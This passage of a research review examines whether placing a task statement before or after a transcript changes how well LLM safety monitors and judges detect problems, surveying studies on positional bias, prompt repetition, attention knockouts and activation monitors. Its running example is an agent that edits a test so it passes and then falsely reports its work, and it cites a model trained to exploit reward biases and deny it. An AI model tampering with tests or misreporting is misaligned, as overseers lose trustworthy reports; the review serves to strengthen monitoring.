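Position can still matter in harder conditions, and the weakest position can depend on the length of the input. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) found that accuracy dipped for evidence in the middle mainly when inputs were shorter. In longer inputs, accuracy was lower when the evidence came earlier. A monitor reading a transcript near its input limit would therefore have more trouble using the user's discount rule in entry 1 than the agent's final claim.

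*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (Zhang, Ping and colleagues, 2026) still treats the problem as unsolved. The paper tests four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on NoLiMa, a benchmark in which the question and the evidence share few words. Average accuracy over lengths from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens was between 11.5 and 28.5 percent. These averages show that the models struggled with long texts, but not that they struggled because the evidence was in the middle.

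Their remedy processes the prompt twice. The first pass measures which sentences the question draws on most, and the second adjusts the position encodings so that those sentences count as closer to the question. This raised one model's accuracy on NoLiMa from 28.5 to 46.1 percent. Evidently, the model's attention had picked out some of the relevant sentences without this adjustment, but the model had failed to use them.

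Monitoring is probably closer to NoLiMa than to McKinnon's questions. The question "Did the agent change a test to make it pass?" shares almost no words with a command that replaces 180 with 190 in a file. A perfect score on questions about ice cream flavours is therefore weak evidence that a monitor will notice such a command in the middle of a transcript.

### Repeating the whole prompt

In February and March 2025, Leviathan and colleagues tested repeating the whole prompt, both text and question, on seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. They used seven benchmarks and ran the three multiple-choice ones in two orders, which gave 70 combinations of model and test. When they told the models not to reason, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 combinations and significantly reduced it in none. Their significance threshold was lenient, with a 10 percent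 false-positive rate, but chance alone would produce only about seven significant results at that rate, and some of those would be reductions in accuracy.

The extra length did not cause the improvement. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length, instead of repeating it, did not raise accuracy. The gains were also larger when the answer options came before the question than when they came after it, as one would expect from the causal mask.

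Some of the largest gains came on a task that Leviathan and colleagues designed to show the effect. The model received a list of 50 names and was then asked which name was 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered correctly 21.3 percent of the time with one copy of the prompt and 97.3 percent with two. A model probably doesn't encode each name's position before it reads the question, because that information is rarely needed. With two copies, it can go through the list again after the question. Putting only the question before and after the list might work as well while adding far fewer tokens, as it did in the lookup task of *Lost in the Middle*. Leviathan and colleagues leave repeating only parts of the prompt to future work.

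When the models reasoned step by step, the benefit of repetition mostly disappeared. In 28 combinations, Leviathan and colleagues found five significant gains, one loss and 22 ties. Chance alone would produce about three significant results, so this is at most weak evidence of a benefit. Their explanation is that reasoning often begins by restating the request, which makes a second copy redundant. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replay Before You Reply*, which is mainly about questions on images, also found that the gains from repeating text shrink when models reason. Even without reasoning, results vary by model. *mmPISA-bench* (2026), a multilingual test of reasoning, found that repetition helped a GPT model but not Claude Haiku, whereas Leviathan and colleagues had found improvements for every model they tested.

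An older technique repeats only the question and tells the model to read it again before it reasons. *PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Xiaohan Xu and colleagues, who found that such "re-reading" improved the reasoning of language models. That result doesn't fit well with Leviathan and colleagues' finding that repetition barely helped when they let models reason. Models that restate a request unprompted may gain less from being told to reread it.

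*Asking Again and Again* (Shaier et al.) put the question into the prompt one, three or five times and found no significant differences. The causal mask gives little reason to expect any when all the copies come after the passage. But the study also found no improvement with copies before the passage, possibly because its questions were about ordinary facts in short passages, which models encode anyway. With 500 questions per dataset, a difference of two or three points between two prompts could easily be chance, so the study can rule out a large benefit more confidently than a small one.

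Partial repetition is meant to keep the benefit of full repetition while adding fewer tokens. Widjaja and colleagues append only the tokens that the model found hardest to predict from the preceding text, assuming that the surrounding text doesn't already supply their information. They also add a short instruction to pay attention to these tokens, which a small add-on network identifies by estimate partway through processing. The table gives percent accuracy for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The last three columns come from RULER, a benchmark of long texts.

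| Prompt | Seven short benchmarks | 4K tokens | 8K tokens | 16K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repetition | 66.9 | 77.7 | 80.0 | 72.3 |
| Full repetition | 68.5 | 79.2 | 82.3 | 72.3 |
| Partial repetition | 68.3 | 80.0 | 83.8 | 73.2 |

On the short benchmarks, partial repetition kept most of the gain with 59.4 percent of the memory for stored results and 79.0 percent of the computation that full repetition needs. At 16,000 tokens, full repetition gave no benefit, and the advantage of partial repetition was less than a point. Widjaja and colleagues also found that full repetition lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, in two of three small models, by 2.2 and 1.1 points. So although Leviathan and colleagues found no losses in their tests, that result doesn't extend to every model.

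Partial repetition selects surprising tokens, whether or not they are relevant to the question. In a transcript, it might repeat the price that the agent changed to 190, but it would also repeat every random file name and unusual error message. A monitor would probably benefit more if someone selected the repeated excerpt with the task in mind.

### From answering questions to monitoring

Most of these experiments used far shorter texts than a monitor receives. The passages in the Shaier studies and most prompts in the repetition tests were at most a few hundred words long. *LongReason* and *TimeStampEval* used texts closer in length to a monitor's, and their results favour opposite orders of question and text.

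The models could also usually rely on the text containing an answer, so they could pick the most likely candidate without deciding whether it was good enough. A monitor has to make that decision for every transcript. Accuracy on answerable questions doesn't measure whether changing the order also raises the false-alarm rate. McCammon did include quotations that were not in the transcript. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly rejected 95 to 100 percent of them across ten transcripts, and in a smaller test the GPT-5 models never reported a false match. These figures don't separate the two orders, and a missing quotation is a simpler case to judge than an honest correction to a mistaken test.

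Another difference is the length of the task statement. The questions in these experiments were typically a line or two, and a model can relate one question to each sentence as it processes the text. A safety policy may run to several pages of definitions and exceptions, most of which are irrelevant to any given entry in the transcript. These experiments don't show whether a model can encode a transcript in light of 30 criteria as well as in light of one, or whether a long policy placed after the transcript would put too much text between the evidence and the verdict.

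Finally, a transcript differs from a Wikipedia passage in that it contains messages that call for a reply. *Lost in the Noise* (2026), a study of how irrelevant material affects reasoning models, put unrelated chat history either before or after the question. When the chat history came after the question, models tended to answer only the last message of the chat, and accuracy fell more than with any other kind of irrelevant material. The paper recommends putting the question at the end. A task-first monitor is in much the same situation, because it reads a chat history after its instructions, and that history may end with a request from the user. Without a clear end marker or a reminder of the task after the transcript, the monitor may respond to that request instead of judging what the agent did.

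## Experiments that look inside the model

Counting correct answers can show that prompt order matters, but not how it changes the model's answer. Abhinandan and colleagues distinguish two ways a question can affect the answer. In steering, an early question changes how the model encodes what follows, while in read-out, the model uses the question as it produces its answer. Researchers can tell the two apart in an open model by recording its hidden states, blocking or overwriting some of them, and checking whether the answer changes. The most detailed experiments of this kind on prompt order used multiple-choice questions about short passages and questions about images.

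### Three explanations for the effect of order

In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Hyunjong Ok and Jaeho Lee tested 21 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The questions came from four reading tests and had four answer options each. One prompt gave the passage, then the question, then the options. The other gave the question, then the options, then the passage. Both ended by asking for a letter from A to D, so a model was unlikely to continue the passage instead of answering. That problem may have affected the Shaier experiments. Average accuracy was 69.26 percent with the passage first and 54.54 percent with the passage last.

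Ok and Lee tested three explanations for this gap of 14.72 points. One was that models have rarely seen the passage last. If that were the cause, instruction tuning should widen the gap, because most instruction data puts the passage first. But across nine pairs of models, the average gap was 14.1 points with instruction tuning and 14.7 without. Five worked examples with the passage last raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. These results make unfamiliarity an unlikely main cause, but they don't rule it out, because exams and textbooks usually print the passage before the questions, so the untuned models were probably more familiar with that order too.

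Ok and Lee also tested whether the models forget the options while processing the passage. They asked the models to repeat each option word for word after the whole prompt. The models succeeded 94.7 percent of the time when the options came before the passage and 93.5 percent when they came after it, so forgetting does not explain the gap.

The remaining explanation was the causal mask, which keeps the options' hidden states from reflecting a passage that comes later. If the mask is the cause, models without one should have no gap. BERT and similar encoders had an average gap of only 0.02 points, but they scored 21 to 24 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so their results can't show whether order matters. Flan-T5, a family of encoder-decoder models, is a fairer comparison. Its four models scored between 53 and 77 percent with the passage first, and their average gap was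 2.30 points. Two versions of Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model in which tokens can attend in both directions, scored about 78 percent and had gaps of −0.4 and 1.5 points. This is good evidence that the mask matters, although Flan-T5 and Dream also differ from the other models in their training.

### Blocking and replacing hidden states

Ok and Lee then altered the model's computation with an attention knockout, which stops chosen tokens from attending to others by setting their attention scores to −∞, as the causal mask does for later tokens. In prompts with the passage before the options, they blocked the options from attending to the passage. If the causal mask explains the accuracy gap between the two orders, accuracy should fall to about the level seen when the options come first.

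Activation patching copies hidden states from one run of a model into another. Ok and Lee ran the same question with the passage first and with the passage last, then copied the options' hidden states from the passage-first run into the middle-to-late layers of the passage-last run. If accuracy is lower in the passage-last run only because the model encodes the options before reading the passage, this should restore it.

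The table gives average accuracy over the 21 models, in percent.

| Prompt | Change | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Passage, question, options | None | 69.3 |
| Passage, question, options | Options blocked from attending to the passage | 42.5 |
| Question, options, passage | None | 54.5 |
| Question, options, passage | Options' hidden states from the other order | 60.5 |
| Question, options, passage | Options repeated after the passage | 62.8 |

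The knockout lowered accuracy by 26.8 points, to well below that of the passage-last prompt, although the options can't attend to the passage there either. It must therefore have disrupted more than the flow of information from the passage to the options, so the 26.8 points overstate how much the options' access to the passage improves accuracy. On the science questions, Qwen2.5-3B fell from 98 percent to 25, which is chance, whereas it scored 93 percent with the passage last. The results for individual models show an average drop of about 40 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama and Gemma, which contradicts the paper's main text, where the drops are similar for all three families. Llama-3.1-8B fit the explanation, falling from 78 to 52 percent on the middle-school exams, close to its 47 percent with the passage last.

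Patching recovered 6.0 points on average, but its effect was also uneven. Qwen3-4B gained 16.6 points, while the six Llama models changed by −5.6 to +1.5 points. Repeating the options after the passage gave a larger and steadier gain of 8.2 points and helped every model.

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the gap in the open models to 7.47 points. An appendix reports the same test on Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model. Without reasoning, it scored 87.4 percent with the passage first and 75.5 percent with the passage last, a gap of 11.84 points. With reasoning, the scores were 92.9 and 90.9 percent, a gap of 1.97 points. A strong model that reasons may therefore lose little when the passage comes last, at least if the passage is short enough for it to reread the relevant lines.

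### The answer options moved with the question

Ok and Lee always moved the question and the answer options together, so the gap could come from moving either one. This is a serious confound for anyone who wants to know where to put a question. A prompt with the question first, then the passage, then the options would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't include one in its main experiments or its appendix.

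The nearest substitute is the prompt that repeats the options after the passage, because it keeps the question in front. It recovered 8.2 points of the 14.7-point gap, so the position of the options seems to account for more than half of the gap, and the position of the question for at most the remaining 6.5 points. This split is rough because the prompt also contains an extra copy of the options.

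In another appendix, Ok and Lee move only the question. Ten models answered questions from SQuAD 2.0, a test with no multiple-choice options, in which the answer is a phrase from the passage. Their average F1 score, which measures the word overlap between a model's answer and the reference, was 61.2 with the passage first, 49.5 with the question first and 17.3 with no passage. The 11.7-point gap between the two orders shows that the position of a question can matter even without options, though the gap for individual models ranged from 0.8 to 17.7 points. When they added four irrelevant passages on similar subjects, the average gap grew to 15.1 points.

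The SQuAD result also limits one of the paper's main claims. Ok and Lee conclude that a passage placed last becomes effectively inaccessible, because the 21 models were about as accurate on the multiple-choice tests with the passage last as with no passage. But on SQuAD, the passage nearly tripled the score even with the question first, so the models did use a passage that came after the question. In the multiple-choice tests, they were bad at comparing the passage with a set of options they had already encoded.

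Whether a monitor faces that difficulty depends on its task statement. A rubric resembles a list of options when the monitor has to choose among several descriptions. Suppose level 2 of a severity scale is "changed a test and said so" and level 3 is "changed a test and concealed it". To choose level 3 for the invented transcript, the monitor has to compare both descriptions with the edit in entry 5 and the false report in entry 7. If the scale comes before the transcript, the hidden states for the two levels can't reflect either entry. Choosing one category from a list of harms has the same structure.

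In a yes/no verdict, the words "yes" and "no" mean the same thing whatever the transcript contains, so encoding them before the monitor reads the transcript does no harm. The monitor only has to compare the transcript with the criterion in the question. For such a verdict, the SQuAD result is a better guide than the multiple-choice results. A checklist of thirty yes/no criteria is somewhere in between, because the monitor doesn't have to choose one item but does have to match each one to the evidence.

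One of the multiple-choice results suggests that nearness to the passage matters as well as the mask. The gap was 22.4 points when the correct option was A and 9.9 points when it was D, the last option before the passage. The mask hides the passage from all four options equally, so it can't explain this difference. Nearness could explain it, but so could a tendency to guess D when a model is unsure. If nearness is the reason, the last items of a rubric placed before a transcript would have an advantage over the first ones.

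### A question before an image

Abhinandan and colleagues changed only the position of the question, and most of their questions were yes-or-no questions. Their models take images as well as text. Such a model turns an image into a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, each covering a small patch, and processes them in the same sequence as the words, so the question can come before or after the image.

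The main test, NaturalBench, has 1,900 groups, each with two images and two questions. A model gets credit for a group only if it answers both questions correctly for both images, which makes it hard to score by guessing. The table gives the share of groups that each model got right. LLaVA-1.5 accepts only one image, so it has no score in the last column.

| Model | Question first | Question last | Question on both sides | Image and question, twice |
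|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.270 | 0.351 | 0.350 | 0.374 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.102 | 0.277 | 0.191 | 0.276 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.276 | 0.355 | 0.365 | 0.393 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.000 | 0.123 | 0.120 | n/a |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.232 | 0.226 | 0.253 | 0.255 |

Four of the five models did clearly worse when the question came first. LLaVA-1.5 did worse because it answered yes to almost everything. A monitor that failed in this way would flag almost every transcript.

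Only Gemma-3-27B showed no significant difference between the two orders. It is the largest of the five models and the only one whose image tokens can attend to one another in both directions. Abhinandan and colleagues say they can't tell which of these properties removes the effect.

Stating the question both before and after the image brought Qwen3-VL-8B back to its question-last score. To check whether extra tokens or computation explained the gain, the researchers tried other additions to the question-first prompt. Adding 5 to 120 padding tokens left the score at about 0.27, and adding copies of the image raised it only to 0.28. Adding a short cue after the image, instead of repeating the full question, gave 0.292. The model evidently needed the content of the question near its answer.

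The best test of whether steering helps is to compare a prompt that has the question at both the start and the end with one that has it only at the end. Both prompts put the question next to the answer, but only the first steers the model. On NaturalBench, the extra copy at the start made no difference for Qwen3-VL-8B, raised Gemma's score by almost three points and lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's by almost nine. On Winoground, a test that pairs similar images with similar captions, it raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 0.318 to 0.375 and Gemma from 0.208 to 0.253. With free-form answers, it lowered Qwen3-VL-8B slightly, from 0.834 to 0.821. An early copy of the question therefore helps with some models and tasks but can hurt with others.

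### What steering changes

Abhinandan and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the image tokens encode. A language model turns its last hidden state into a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this final step to hidden states at other tokens and layers to show roughly which words each state is closest to. One question was whether an adult was chasing a child. When the question came last, the patches that showed the scene came out as words like "boy" and "running". When it came first, some of the same patches came out as "adult", "chase" and "child", yet the model answered correctly only when the question came last.

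The researchers also measured how far a question moves the image's hidden states from those of the image alone, using a similarity score on which 1 means no change in direction. With the question last, the average was 0.91. The system message at the start must have caused this shift, since the mask prevents a later question from affecting the image's hidden states. With the question first, the average fell to 0.86, and to 0.62 in the most affected patches.

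This change may have little to do with the content of the question. For one picture of a cat asleep near a television, the researchers asked either what the cat was doing or what sport was on. The two questions changed the image's hidden states in almost the same way, and only about 5 percent of the change was specific to the question. It also was not concentrated on the cat or the television. One picture can't show how typical this is, but it is a reason not to assume that steering singles out the relevant part of the input. A task-first prompt about test tampering might change how a monitor encodes an entire transcript without making entry 5 stand out.

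### What the answer draws on

The share of attention that went from the answer position to the question peaked at 0.068 across layers when the question came first, compared with 0.148 when it came last and 0.144 when it came both first and last. These averages come from 150 cases that the researchers chose because the model was right with the question last and wrong with it first, so they probably exaggerate the typical difference.

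Low attention might be harmless, so the researchers also ran a knockout experiment on 250 yes/no cases, selected without regard to outcome. They blocked Qwen3-VL-8B's answer position from attending to the question, the image, or a random stretch of text of the same size. The table shows the change in accuracy.

| Blocked from the answer position | Question first | Question last |
|---|---|---|
| Question | +0.004 | −0.056 |
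| Image | −0.096 | 0.000 |
| Random text | +0.004 | −0.008 |

Only the two losses of more than 0.05 were statistically significant. Abhinandan and colleagues conclude that the model draws on the question directly when it answers only if the question comes after the image. When the question comes first, they argue, steering works but read-out fails.

The table doesn't quite establish this. When the question came last, blocking the image had no effect, but information about the image must still have reached the answer through the question's tokens, which had already attended to it. With the question first, information about the question could equally have reached the answer through the image tokens. Abhinandan and colleagues acknowledge such indirect routes. The knockout does show that in each order the answer draws directly on whichever part came later. Accuracy without any knockout was also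 only 0.576 with the question first and 0.588 with it last, so it could fall only slightly before reaching the 0.5 expected from guessing.

On this reading, the question-last prompt scores higher because question tokens that carry information from an image are more useful for the answer than image tokens that carry information from a question. Training could be one reason, since the developers of these models recommend putting the image first. The researchers also found that format mattered when the content was identical, with two image-then-question pairs scoring 0.374 and two question-then-image pairs scoring 0.354. Adding another copy of the question at the end of the lower-scoring prompt did not help, so the question's distance from the answer did not explain the lower score.

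Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, found the same effect independently. Across three models and three benchmarks, accuracy was 6 to 26 points higher with the image first. They too moved the answer options along with the question, which may partly explain their larger gaps. On one benchmark, InternVL2-8B scored 61.6 percent with the image first, 35.5 percent with the question first and 29.2 percent with no image, so the image added only about six points when the question came first. Together with the knockout experiment, this suggests that putting the question first mainly impairs the model's ability to combine the question and the image, rather than its access to either one.

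Gupta and Gandelsman looked for where in the model the failure arises. They copied the hidden state of the final token from the image-first run into the question-first run, one layer at a time. Before layer 17 this rarely corrected a wrong answer. The success rate rose sharply at layers 18 to 20, and later layers added little. They conclude that the failure is concentrated in this narrow band. A simpler explanation is that the answer reaches the final token at about that depth, so copying the state at that layer or later copies the answer. They also briefly retrained the model on each example to match its own image-first prediction. Adjusting any one of the six blocks of layers they compared recovered at least 25 of the 26 missing points, which also makes it less likely that the fault lies in one narrow band.

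### A text model that marks matches as it reads

*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) found that steering changes how a text model processes a list, whereas the image studies might suggest that steering makes little difference. The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B short lists, such as bus, peach, scooter, phone and pen, and asked which item was a fruit. The model was right 99.3 percent of the time whether the question came before or after the list, but the order changed how it found the answer.

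When the question came after the list, the model searched the list at the end. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, each of which computes its own attention weights. Fewer than 2 percent of the model's heads encoded the criterion, in this case "is a fruit", at the answer position and attended to the item that met it. When the researchers disabled these heads, accuracy on questions the model had answered correctly fell to 22.5 percent. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads left accuracy at 99.6 percent.

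When the question came first, the model mostly relied on marks it had made while reading. As it processed each item, it encoded in the item's hidden states whether the item matched the question. When the researchers removed these marks by replacing each item's hidden states with those of the same word in a neutral text, accuracy fell to 46 percent with the question first but was still 96 percent with the question last. They then transplanted hidden states so that the only marked item was one that did not match the question, and the model consistently chose that item.

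This is direct evidence for both effects in text. A monitor with a task-first prompt could mark the edit in entry 5 as a match while reading it, and would then only have to find the mark. The search heads stayed partly active when the question came first, so the model doesn't entirely give up one method when it uses the other.

The study also offers evidence about which criteria suit a task-last prompt. The researchers located the search heads using categories of objects, then tested them by copying the criterion the heads had encoded into a prompt with a different list. The copied criterion made the model pick the matching item in 86 percent of cases for categories of objects and 84 percent for professions, but only 4 percent for rhymes. The heads seem to search information that the model encodes about a word anyway, such as a person's profession. This fits the prediction from the architecture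 that putting the task last hurts performance most when the criterion is unusual, although the model may use other heads to find rhymes.

Telling the model at the start of the prompt to recall the nationality of the people listed also helped, raising the success rate of the researchers' intervention for nationality from 50 to 63 percent. This suggests that a prompt that puts the task last could benefit from an opening sentence on what kind of information will matter, although the success rate doesn't measure the model's accuracy.

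However, Sen Sharma and colleagues also tested the task closest to a monitor's, which was answering yes/no questions such as whether the list contained a kitchen appliance. Disabling the heads they had located for this task left accuracy at 98.6 percent. The model evidently has some other way of detecting that something is present, which the researchers didn't identify.

### Long transcripts and larger models

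A monitor judges a whole text instead of picking an item from it. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested this kind of judgement by asking models whether a German text was written by a person or an AI. Sensitivity was measured as the difference between a model's average scores for the two kinds of text, in standard deviations. Zero is chance, and a negative value means the averages are in the wrong order. The table shows the sensitivity of two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning on example dialogues.

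| Model | Question after the text | Question before the text |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus, before fine-tuning | 0.43 | 0.36 |
| Apertus, after | −0.04 | −0.19 |
| OLMo 2, before fine-tuning | −0.12 | 0.09 |
| OLMo 2, after | −0.50 | −0.42 |

Whether the question came before or after the text made little difference, and in no consistent direction. The comparison is weak because the judgements were poor in every condition and the prompt with the question last already named the two alternatives before the text. Simple classifiers trained on the models' hidden states separated the two kinds of text well, so the models had encoded the difference but did not use it in their answers, even when the question came right before the answer.

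Training can also improve a model's answers when the question comes first. Laubrock asked the same models whether negated statements about cities and countries were true, putting the question before the statement. A classifier could read the truth perfectly from OLMo 2's hidden states, but the sensitivity of the model's own answers was only 0.80. Fine-tuning raised it to 3.36. If this carries over to longer texts, a developer who trains a monitor on task-first prompts may get one that handles that order well, even if general-purpose models don't.

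Size alone doesn't remove the effect of order. On their logic test, Ok and Lee found a 20-point gap between orders in the 80-billion-parameter Qwen3-Next and a gap of nearly 12 points in Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning. Llama-3.3-70B had no gap on short lists, but the task was so easy that much smaller models had none either. Reasoning makes more difference than size. When Gupta and Gandelsman compared Qwen3-VL-8B with a version that reasons before it answers, the gap fell from 19.0 to 7.2 points on one benchmark, but only from 6.1 to 5.0 on another.

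The effect of length is harder to extrapolate. Abhinandan and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL-8B the same images at different resolutions. The gap widened from 0.05 to 0.08 as the image grew from 64 to 324 tokens, and then levelled off. In Ok and Lee's tests, the gap was 6 to 7 points for the shortest passages and 21 to 25 for passages three or four times as long, but those tests also differed in subject and difficulty. Even the longest passages, which averaged a few hundred words, were far shorter than a long transcript.

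Unlike most images, a transcript contains instructions that compete with the task statement, so read-out from a distant task statement could be worse. It could also be better, because chat models have been trained extensively to follow a system message at the start of a long conversation, whereas the image models were mostly trained with the image first.

Sen Sharma and colleagues' replacement test could partly answer this question for an open model used as a monitor. A researcher would put the task first, replace the hidden states of entry 5 with those from a prompt with an unrelated task, and check whether the verdict changes. If it does, the verdict depends on the monitor having the task while it processes the edit. If it doesn't, the monitor evaluates the edit only at the end, and the task statement could just as well come last.

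## Tests of prompt order in LLM judges and monitors

No published experiment appears to have tested whether moving the whole task statement from before the transcript to after it changes the detection and false-alarm rates of a safety monitor that writes a verdict. The same seems to be true of other LLM judges. Researchers who test graders usually change the content of the criteria but not their position, as Yoshida (2025) did with essay graders in *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*. The closest experiments add an early copy of a monitor's question, or ask the question only after a model has finished processing a conversation.

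### An early copy of the monitor's question

In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) tested monitors that read a model's hidden states instead of its written answer. They gave a version of GPT-4o a passage and a yes/no question, such as whether the passage contained violence. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the correct label from the hidden state of the last token. The tasks were detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers to factual questions, and telling positive film reviews from negative ones.

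One prompt named the category before the passage and asked about it again afterwards, while another mentioned it only afterwards. For comparison, the researchers also trained probes on passages with no question. The probes worked better with a question, especially when there were few labelled examples to train on. Asking only at the end was "almost as big an improvement" as asking on both sides. The paper shows the difference only in graphs, but Tillman and Mossing say that also naming the category before the passage would have slightly improved their main results. They asked only at the end because that takes less compute when there are many categories.

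Their question-last prompt gave the model less warning than most task-last prompts do. It had no role sentence and no marker at the start of the passage, so the model didn't know beforehand that it would have to judge what it was reading. It still did nearly as well as the question-first prompt, which suggests that GPT-4o encodes violence or harassment even when it hasn't been asked about them. This fits the prediction from the architecture that putting the task last hurts performance least when the criterion is familiar.

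The experiment didn't test prompts with the question only at the start, so it can't show what a monitor loses when its policy is in the system message and nothing follows the transcript. The moderation passages were short, with hundreds of tokens each. A trained probe may also pick up information that the model would not use in its own answer. Tillman and Mossing scored the model's own yes/no answers, but only when the question came both before and after the passage.

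### Questions asked after the model has finished

Another way to monitor a transcript is to also ask the model that produced it a question right after the last message. The model computed its hidden states while doing its own task, before anyone mentioned monitoring. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works in four models with 12 to 32 billion parameters in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*

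The models read anecdotes from an online forum and judged whether the person who posted each one was in the wrong. Each model judged each anecdote twice, once with a neutral prompt and once with a hint from the user that favoured one answer. The researchers kept the cases in which the model gave the hinted answer, and labelled a case positive if the model had answered differently without the hint. The monitor received only the conversation with the hint, followed by a question asking whether the answer would have been different without it. It had to reply yes or no without reasoning.

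To train the monitors, Oldfield and colleagues froze the hidden states of the conversation and added an adapter, a small set of extra weights that took effect only after the conversation had ended. Training could therefore change only how the model used those states. The researchers also trained monitors on altered copies of the conversation. The table gives each monitor's AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one (chance is 0.5).

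| Monitor | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question after the conversation, no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Question after the conversation, trained | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Trained, conversation pasted in as text | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Trained, with a notice before the conversation | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Trained, conversation paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
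| No question, only the model's confidence in its answer | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The trained and untrained monitors worked from the same frozen states, so those states must have contained most of the necessary information before the question was added, and the untrained monitors failed to use it. Laubrock found much the same when models classified texts as written by a person or an AI.

A separate monitor usually receives a transcript as pasted text, so the version with the conversation pasted in is the most relevant to it. That version scored only 0.004 to 0.014 below the version with the original conversation. Telling the model at the start that it would see a completed conversation from an earlier run did not improve on the original either. Oldfield and colleagues found similarly small differences in a second task, where a tool result contained an instruction to accept a proposed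 code change.

These results are encouraging for task-last monitors, but the question about the hint suits them unusually well. The last row of the table shows that the model's confidence in its answer is nearly enough to settle that question, and a model has to compute that confidence to answer at all. Answering does not require it to compute whether an edit exceeds a company's 5 percent limit. Each monitor also trained on roughly 7,000 to 8,000 examples of a single question, so the untrained scores are a better guide for a developer who writes a new question and wants an answer the same day. Oldfield and colleagues did not test a question placed before the conversation, and they note that prompting the model during the transcript might improve the monitors.

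### A reviewer that is active during the transcript

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) varied how the model processed the transcript, but with an adapter instead of an instruction. The model was a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases in its reward system and to deny doing so. Dietz and colleagues trained an adapter that made the model review its own response honestly. In one design, the adapter was active from the start of the conversation, so it could change how the model encoded the response under review. In the other, it became active only after the response.

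The training examples came from either the ordinary Llama model or the model under review. The results below are restated as detection and false-alarm rates.

| Adapter active | Source of training examples | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | Ordinary Llama | 96.6% | 4.7% |
| Throughout | Model under review | 96.3% | 4.4% |
| Only after the response | Ordinary Llama | 78.0% | 8.5% |
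| Only after the response | Model under review | 96.6% | 22.0% |

When the examples came from the model under review, the two designs caught almost the same share of bad responses, but the one that became active late raised five times as many false alarms.

This is the best available evidence that a monitor can benefit from encoding a transcript for the purpose of reviewing it. It doesn't show that a sentence at the top of a prompt would have the same effect, because training can change a model's computation far more than an instruction does. In both designs, the text specifying what to review came after the response. Before that text, the adapter added at most a general readiness to review, since it had been trained on many kinds of misconduct. Dietz and colleagues also trained each configuration only once and reported the best of two to four wordings for each.

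### System message or user message

A study from Orq, a company that sells tools for running LLM judges, resembles a direct test of position. In *Does System Prompt Placement Matter for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Martyr compared five prompt arrangements across ten models in February 2026. One arrangement put all the instructions in the user message, another put nearly all of them in the system message, and the three in between moved a role sentence, the framing of the task or most of the rubric. The judges scored single responses, chose between pairs, labelled content as safe or unsafe, and gave feedback on pairs of responses.

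Martyr made 34 comparisons and found three with p below 0.05, two of which came from problems in parsing the judges' output. Chance alone would produce one or two such results in 34 tests. The largest gains, 6 to 7 percentage points, were not significant.

With about 100 examples per arrangement, the study could have detected only large effects. If accuracy is near 50 percent and each arrangement gets its own 100 examples, two equally good arrangements will score within about 14 points of each other 95 percent of the time. Martyr puts the smallest detectable effect at around 15 points and estimates that detecting a 3-point effect would take about 2,000 examples per arrangement.

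A different statistical test might have detected more differences in the same data. Martyr used Fisher's exact test, which treats the two sets of verdicts as unrelated, although the content was the same in every arrangement. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy at choosing between responses rose from 45 to 52 percent when a role sentence moved to the system message, with p = 0.40. If that gain consisted of eight corrected verdicts and one new error, a test that compares the verdicts example by example would give p = 0.04. Tests of prompt order on a monitor should run every transcript in both orders and compare the two verdicts on each.

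Some of the study's figures also disagree. In the text, Llama 3.1 8B falls from 91 to 85 percent on safety classification when nearly everything moves to the system message, but in the table it starts at 84 percent and drops 5 points. Three results are significant according to the summary, but none are according to the conclusion. The text puts the largest gap between models on the same task at 20 points, but the table for choosing between responses shows a gap of 35. These discrepancies are as large as some of the effects under discussion.

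More importantly, the study probably never put the task after the content to be judged. Martyr does not print the full prompts, but the description of each arrangement lists the instructions and rubric before that content, so all five appear to put the task first and to differ in message type. The study is weak evidence that a developer can move a policy between the system and user messages without a very large change in accuracy, and no evidence on whether the policy should come before or after the transcript.

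### The order of items within a rubric

Order effects inside the task statement are much better documented. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, asked six open models to score texts from 1 to 5, with a description of each score. They presented the five descriptions in ten different orders, arranged so that every score appeared exactly twice in every position. A judge with no preference for a position would then choose each position 20 percent of the time, whatever scores the texts deserved. On a set of news summaries, the judges chose the first and last positions this often:

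| Judge | First position | Last position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
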